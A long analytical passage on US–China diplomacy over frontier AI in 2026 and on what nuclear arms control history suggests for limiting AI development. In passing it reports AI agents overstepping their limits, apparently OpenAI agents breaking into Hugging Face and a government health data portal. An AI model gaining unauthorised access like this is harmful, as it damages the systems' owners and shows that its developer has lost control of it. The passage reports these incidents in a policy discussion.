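Both countries signed another declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, this one endorsed by more than 80 countries and largely about spreading the benefits of AI. At a meeting in A Coruña, Spain, the same month, both declined to sign a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The summit declarations that both have signed contain no specific commitments for either country.

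The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also consider banning certain uses, but each state decides for itself whether to do so. The convention exempts national defence and most research on unreleased systems, so it would barely affect frontier training runs. The United States signed under President Biden but is not bound unless it ratifies, and China has not signed.

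The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. This includes American and Chinese companies, but the Act does not limit how fast they develop AI either.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without recommending policy, and the panel's mandate excludes military AI. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China, voted to approve the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

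| Undertaking | Legal force | United States | China | Nearest thing to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | None | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | None | Signed | Did not sign | A promise to work out risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, 2025 | None | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | Signed | Signed | None |
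| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binds states that ratify | Signed only | Outside | States consider banning some uses |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | None | Opposed the panel's membership | Supports | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | None | Joined | Joined | Human control of nuclear weapons |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | None | Joined | Joined | None |

### Talks that lapsed and started again

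The last two agreements in the table matter most for frontier AI, because they are between only the United States and China. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Their officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024.

The two delegations seem to have wanted different things. White House and State Department officials who worked on technology and security led the American side. China put its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, with technical ministries in support. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady overall relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The meeting ended without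 a joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looked ahead to the new dialogue of 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Both gave up little by agreeing, since the United States had already adopted the same rule for its own forces in 2022 and neither country is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement also doesn't define human control or provide a way to check it.

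The Geneva talks did not continue after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames how the channel was staffed, but the new administration's attitude may have mattered as much. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested.

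Alarm about Mythos, a model Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, revived the talks. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and officials in Washington and Beijing were worried enough to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. After the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive.

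### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published its own list of results, nearly identical in substance. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, in which AI is the seventh of eight items. The countries would set up an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes an American fact sheet with the same commitments in almost the same words.

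The most visible difference is in what the two governments call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list mentions only AI. The difference is small, but it means the two accounts differ even on a simple point that the governments had supposedly agreed.

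Their leaders also described the purpose differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke of managing AI and keeping it under human control. Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'* adds that Xi wanted the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, which was probably a complaint about American limits on chip sales. Neither leader proposed slower development, so they may have been closer on pacing than their language suggests.

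### What happened in November

Bessent described the plans in more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, and would establish the direct channel for warnings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as cautioning that "our interests will not always coincide". VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

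Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved when AI contributes to military decisions, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and for human control of AI in general, but does not mention the armed forces. Because only the US side has described the military commitment, in a television interview, it would be hard to hold either government to it.

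On the same day, Trump announced something broader, saying that AI might be "too super", so he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese newspaper group, the governments had confirmed the November round of the dialogue for the 27th. It is not confirmed that the teams met that day, and neither government is known to have announced a result. The month's main results were therefore a spoken understanding on military AI and a promise of future guardrails.

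### What the incident channel still needs

An incident channel is a direct line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. Officials and journalists often compare it to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, but a government that knows when it has launched a missile may not know when a company's AI agents have broken into a foreign computer. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and they would probably need technical staff.

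Existing reporting rules are poorly suited to the purpose. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to a state office, which can forward them to the federal government but doesn't have to. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule was not written for models that misbehave in testing. Companies also need time to find out what happened. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

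A hypothetical example shows why domestic reporting has to come before warnings between governments. Suppose Chinese officials find American AI agents inside a hospital's network and think there is a 30 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If Washington warns Beijing after 90 percent of accidents, but also disguises half of its attacks with the same warning, then a warning lowers the estimate to about 19 percent and silence raises it to about 68 percent. But if American companies report so little that Washington can warn of only 40 percent of accidents, a warning raises the estimate to about 35 percent. Beijing would then be right to distrust warnings, because they would accompany 50 percent of attacks but only 40 percent of accidents.

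Experts disagree on the threshold for using the channel. Triolo expects a likely trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would cover many more incidents, including ones like the breach of a government health data portal that Australia blamed on an OpenAI agent. Under Chan's, governments might not use the channel for a break-in that did little damage but showed that a developer had lost control of its agents. Governments would learn more with the lower threshold, but would also have to reveal more about what their companies' unreleased models can do.

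Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can honestly report an accident but is unlikely to report its own attack. If an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, she would want both leaders to hear about it quickly.

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) describes the plan as a way for either nation to alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. If a criminal in a third country uses a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American bank, China may know less about the incident than the bank does. For open-weight models, the governments would therefore also have to decide whether the duty to warn falls on the country where a model was made or the country where someone is running it.

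Staffing may determine whether the channel outlasts its creators, as the fate of the Geneva talks suggests. Triolo thinks existing AI safety institutions could run it. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and China has a network of research institutions that serves as its counterpart to Western safety institutes. Bessent and He currently run the dialogue through the arrangements for trade talks. This gives it powerful sponsors, but a tariff dispute could interrupt warnings about AI.

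### What stands in the way

Both governments want their own country to lead. In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who is in charge of the American side of the dialogue, wanted the United States to stay ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He still held that view after Shenzhen, when he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

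Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, believes that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. That makes a slowdown hard to negotiate, because a freeze by both countries would keep China in second place, while the United States would give up its lead if it slowed alone or slowed more than China. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on.

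Trump has also rejected a slowdown. The day after Xi's visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, although he called for care and thought it had some bad elements. His position leaves the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* without the sponsor they wanted, and no other government can make American companies comply.

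"Joint guardrails" might still fit that position. Trump had already accepted voluntary internal controls in the White House accord with the companies, and he could accept similar ones between states. Rules on testing or military use need not slow development much. Some politicians want far more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Such legislation would have to get past a president who has promised the opposite.

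Export controls are a more immediate source of distrust. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been able to rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China could also restrict exports of critical minerals such as gallium and germanium. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy is still the H200, a second-tier model that requires a licence.

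Washington could offer to relax these controls in exchange for Chinese restraint under an agreement on pacing. But the controls give Chinese officials good reason to see an American proposal to limit compute for safety's sake as another attempt to hold China back. The Trump administration is also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, so Beijing cannot be sure that a concession from one will survive opposition from the other.

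The United States and China also disagree about who should write the rules. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to impose centralised control of AI. China prefers to work through the UN, where it can count on the support of many developing countries, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Direct agreements avoid this dispute, which may explain why the two governments have made more progress with each other than at the UN. But such agreements leave out Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and every other country where a frontier developer might set up.

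Diplomacy has moved much more slowly than the technology. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, but the talks took place six months later. Their statement on nuclear weapons came six months after that, and the Beijing summit revived the subject roughly a year and a half later. Even after the relatively quick agreement of September, the next meeting was scheduled for two months later, and Anthropic alone released two new models in that time. If governments negotiated a limit on a particular kind of model, companies might move past it before anyone signed.

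Even willing governments would struggle to adapt arms control to AI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, broadly agree on that but disagree on whether slowing down is wise. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals have built, which a fast and open race might shorten. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners. A government that accepted Kreps's argument could refuse a slowdown for the sake of stability as well as to win.

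Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, explain why inspection would be so difficult. Nuclear weapons depend on a narrow set of visible facilities, while military and civilian AI often share the same chips and software. An inspector who could find a forbidden military system would have to look at a large part of the country's economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products and exclude others from their markets. This would use commercial self-interest to support an agreement between states, but it would distinguish military AI from civilian AI without slowing either. (Proposed treaties that would limit AI training itself face the problem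 of inspection in full.)

### Why they might still agree

Neither the United States nor China gains from an AI accident that it cannot contain. National borders are no barrier to agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, and a more capable group could do as much harm in Shanghai as in San Francisco. Terrorists and criminals also threaten both countries. James Fearon, who contributed to the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, expects advanced AI to leave nuclear deterrence between great powers largely intact. He worries more that it will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Both governments would want to prevent that even if they remained bitter rivals.

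Both governments would also be safer if neither mistook an accident for an attack. Karl Mueller, in a paper from the same collection, argues that stability depends as much on what leaders believe about AI as on what it can do. If one government wrongly believes that the other is about to gain a way to disarm it, it may attack first. Exchanging information could correct some of those beliefs without either side having to abandon the race.

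The governments' record since May 2026 gives some grounds for optimism. The Trump administration had shown little interest in talking about AI, but it took up the subject after a single model caused alarm. In September, Trump wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, but by late November he was promising joint guardrails. By then, technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had turned against unlimited growth in data centres. His position is evidently less fixed than his speeches imply, and it seems to change in response to trouble.

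Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Agreeing to warn each other about dangerous accidents, or putting their understanding on military AI in writing, would be worthwhile even if both kept racing. An agreement on pacing needs much more. As in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, each government would have to expect racing to do it more harm than accelerating alone could do it good. Nothing that Trump or Xi has said in public suggests that either expects that much harm.

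## What does nuclear arms control show about agreements between states?

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now, yet they signed more than a dozen agreements on nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1991. Some of these agreements took only months to negotiate and still operate. Another, which took seven years to negotiate, rid both countries of a whole class of missiles but collapsed three decades later.

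### A plan to prevent the race

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its representative in the United Nations talks on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the Americans would hand over their bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was already trying to build a bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan that December, and its opposition kept the Security Council from adopting the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

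*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned to build a bomb, while the Americans already knew how. A freeze on AI development today would similarly keep China behind the United States, though by a much smaller gap.

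### Two agreements after a fright

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. Eight months later their governments agreed to set up a hotline, which carried text by teleprinter. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The hotline limits no weapons and needs no inspectors, which helps explain why the two sides agreed on it quickly and have kept it since. The United States and Russia also run nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that Washington used the link between these centres on 11 September 2001 to assure the Kremlin that its defensive measures were not aimed at Russia.

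A direct line helps only if the right people get the message. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile because Norway's advance notice had not reached them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The planned channel for AI incidents could fail in either of these ways.

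The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 ended five years of talks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but small underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. The United States therefore wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union offered two or three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished in less than two weeks. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own instruments.

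The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force and has prevented a great deal of radioactive fallout. It did not stop the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

### Keeping the weapons from spreading

Governments negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) between 1965 and 1968. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. About 190 states belong.

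Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare these declarations with what they find, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits. The system took a long time to build. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the agency's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model inspection agreement came in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding in 1957.

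The inspections also had a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in secret while passing inspections of its declared material. Since 1997 the agency has had wider powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them.

The NPT demands much more of countries without nuclear weapons than of the superpowers that led the negotiations. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained by keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, had asked the Soviet Union to give up its own nuclear ambitions.

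### A ban that nobody checked

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Negotiators finished it less than three years after Britain proposed a draft, partly because they left out inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it lost little by signing.

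The Soviet Union signed too, then greatly expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

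The convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected. With the payoffs of the simple repeated game, retaliation after 14 yearly rounds would deter a government only if it gave next year more than 95 percent of the weight it gave this year. The lack of inspections also did harm by leaving Soviet suspicions uncorrected. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

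It is less certain that inspections would have worked. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a guilty government could have cleaned a laboratory before visitors arrived. Governments spent six years drafting an inspection system before the United States rejected it in 2001. Drug companies had lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force without an inspection system.

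### How inspectors checked the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors followed the missiles through every stage:

1. **Counting.** Each government declared how many missiles it had and where they were. In the summer of 1988 inspectors from the other side visited the declared sites to check the numbers.
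2. **Destruction.** Inspectors watched as crews burned, crushed or blew up the missiles.
3. **Short-notice visits.** An inspection team gave 16 hours' notice before it entered the country, and named the site it wanted to see only after it had arrived. The hosts then had nine hours to take it there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year at first and 10 a year by the end, or 185 over 13 years.
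4. **Watching a factory gate.** Up to 30 inspectors from each side lived beside one missile plant in the other's country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what came out.

The Votkinsk plant made a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, but one of its stages was very similar to part of a banned missile. The Americans needed to tell the two apart without learning the permitted missile's secrets. They measured the containers that left the plant and X-rayed part of the contents, but could look inside only a few each year.

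By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

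The five years between accusation and withdrawal give some support to sceptics of arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process alive. A state that expects such patience has less reason to comply. But withdrawal freed Russia to deploy the missiles openly, so waiting was not clearly the worse choice.

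### The end of New START

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010 after about a year of talks, was the last treaty to limit the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The two sides exchanged data and notified each other when they moved missiles, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. The host country could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

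Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. He said Russia could not accept American visits to its nuclear sites while NATO countries sought its defeat in Ukraine. For its last three years, the treaty was in force without inspections or the required exchanges of data. It expired on 5 February 2026.

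Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump did not accept, because he wanted a new treaty that included China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), negotiators reportedly discussed an informal deal to observe the limits for six months, but a Kremlin spokesman said any extension would have to be formal. The two countries did agree to restore high-level military contact.

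On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in the text of their promise, but points out that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The next day the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov as saying he saw no grounds to say that formal talks would begin. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three governments were discussing a promise to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, but no joint promise is known to have followed.

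China is reluctant to join nuclear arms control because it is still catching up and would gain little from a limit at today's numbers. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, with China expected to reach about 1,000 by 2030. Disputes over other issues may also get in the way. China and the United States held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan. A similar dispute could end the new dialogue on AI.

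### Successes and failures in numbers

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and has roughly 12,000 now. Treaties account for only part of the decline. The total kept rising for 14 years after the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, and fell mainly because the Cold War ended. Some of the largest cuts involved no treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. Nobody verified these cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not made all of the ones it promised.

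Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) probably made a large difference, although American protection and pressure also persuaded allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying to build nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

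States have also abandoned many treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three more: the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

| Agreement | Time to negotiate | How the parties checked it | Position in December 2026 |
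|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | 8 months | No check needed | Still operates |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 5 years | Own instruments | In force |
| NPT, 1968 | 3 years | IAEA inspectors | In force, with one withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Under 3 years | No inspections | In force, after a major secret violation |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 7 years | Inspectors from each side | Ended in 2019 |
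| New START, 2010 | 1 year | Inspectors from each side | Expired in February 2026 |

The agreements that survive are the ones that require the superpowers to give up the least. Both treaties in the table that limited the superpowers' own missiles have ended, even though they had the closest inspections. Inspectors can reveal cheating, but they cannot give a government a reason to stay in a treaty it thinks it would be better off leaving. An agreement on pacing AI development would have to restrain the two leading AI powers themselves, so it resembles the treaties that ended more than those that lasted.

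Agreements also did not remove the danger of accidental war. In November 1979, American computers displayed a full-scale Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Eight decades without a nuclear war are weak evidence that the precautions were adequate. Even if the risk had been 1 percent every year, there would have been about a 45 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

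### Why arms control is so rare

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply if they agreed to build less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they fail to do so because inspections close enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack or outbuild the inspected state. They think the usual explanation, that each rival fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by allowing inspections.

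The transparency–security trade-off is that the inspections needed to verify an agreement can also expose a country to attack. In an invented example, a country promises to build no medium-range missiles, and its rival will believe the promise only with at least an 80 percent chance of catching a violation each year. Satellites provide 40 percent, and each military base open to inspectors adds 10 points, so the rival needs to see four bases. But each visit also shows the rival where the country's defences are weak. Suppose the rival values peace at 60 and a surprise attack at 45, plus 5 for each open base. Three open bases make attack as attractive as peace, and a fourth makes it more attractive, at 65. The country can safely open no more than three bases, so the two cannot make a deal, although both would prefer one to an arms race.

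Better inspection methods can make the deal possible. If inspectors use a device that identifies banned missiles and shows them little else, each base they inspect might add only 2 to the value of an attack. Inspecting four bases then raises that value to 53, well below the value of peace.

The INF negotiations went much the same way. Between 1980 and 1983 the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. In the talks of 1985–87 they proposed permanent access to a single factory and a sensor at its gate. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Gorbachev had come to power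 in 1985, so the change also fits Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, which argues, according to New Books Network, that uncertainty created by domestic political change can make arms control possible.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off elsewhere. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly make bombers. Britain resisted inspections because they would show how few supplies it had. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security, although it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. Inspectors could have given Washington information that helped his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt, and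 the United States invaded in 2003.

Rivals can make a deal without inspectors when satellites or spies provide enough information. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but a similar limit succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved.

Their model also implies that if inspections carried no military risk, two rivals could always make a deal, however quickly one of them could build a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of any breach at once and could respond as fast as it could have without an agreement. This partly answers the fear that a race to AGI may allow only one round, but it depends on both sides preferring the deal to the race.

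Critics can fairly question that condition. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that solving the technical problem of verification matters only once both rivals are seriously open to a deal, and it doubted that they were. Governments may also negotiate for reasons other than saving money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes the goals of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three together in the ABM Treaty. A state that hopes for advantage may reject an agreement that treats both sides equally, even if it is perfectly verifiable.

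### Where AI resembles nuclear weapons, and where it does not

Many of the works in Hatz's review compare AI with nuclear technology because both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do global harm. Critics reply that AI is a general technology that private companies develop, and that software is easier to hide and changes faster than bombs. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it can show what is unlikely to work and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But it relies on a single history, and nobody knows how that history would have gone without the treaties.

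How visible AI development is depends on what an inspector needs to see. A very large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship. But the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an outside observer cannot easily tell which use is under way, much as the British could not tell an airliner factory from a bomber factory. Baker, one of the writers in Hatz's review, believes that checks on chips could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have solved. Data centres also hold trade secrets and may do military work, so the trade-off between transparency and security could be severe.

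States ran the early nuclear programmes themselves, while companies lead in AI, but so few companies can afford to compete that their number is not a major obstacle to agreement. Belfield estimated in 2024 that rules on frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 of them. Even fewer companies, only one to three, can carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control.

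Copying is a bigger problem. A country that obtains a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which take years to produce, but someone who obtains a trained model needs only enough computers to run it. Hatz reports that even leading advocates of chip controls see the release of trained models as a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

Nuclear technology and AI differ most in how easily their civilian uses can be separated from their dangerous ones. A power station can generate electricity without making a bomb, so the NPT can offer peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. With AI, the ability that finds a dangerous flaw in software is the same one customers pay for to repair it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such overlap complicates arms control across many technologies.

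AI's civilian value also weakens Coe and Vaynman's case for a deal. In their model, building arms is purely a cost, so an agreement creates savings for the rivals to share. AI development earns money even if nobody uses it for war, so an agreement to slow it would have to make up for the lost income. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s could have made limits on tanks easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but such a ban would have cost their economies too much. The same objection applies to a broad limit on training AI models, unless governments believe the danger outweighs the lost income.

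The speed of AI progress is another problem for negotiators. Medium-range missiles changed little during the INF talks. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability halved every year, a limit on computing power proposed at the start of seven years of talks would, by the end, allow capabilities that had first required 128 times as much. Governments would need to revise such a limit often, and each revision would give a reluctant party another chance to leave.

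Finally, most nuclear limits came after the weapons existed. Leaders had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and the superpowers accepted limits on their own missiles only when each already had enough to destroy the other. Under a pacing agreement, governments would give up abilities that nobody has yet, because of a danger that experts still dispute. The Baruch Plan was an attempt to stop an arms race near its beginning, and it failed. Governments did later ban nuclear weapons from Antarctica, orbit and the seabed before anyone had put them there, but they had little wish to do so.

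The years just after 1945 are also somewhat encouraging, because Zaidi and Dafoe found that the shock of the bomb made leaders consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The agreements of 1963 followed a similar shock. Alarm over Mythos revived the talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026, but so far the talks have produced something closer to a hotline than a limit.

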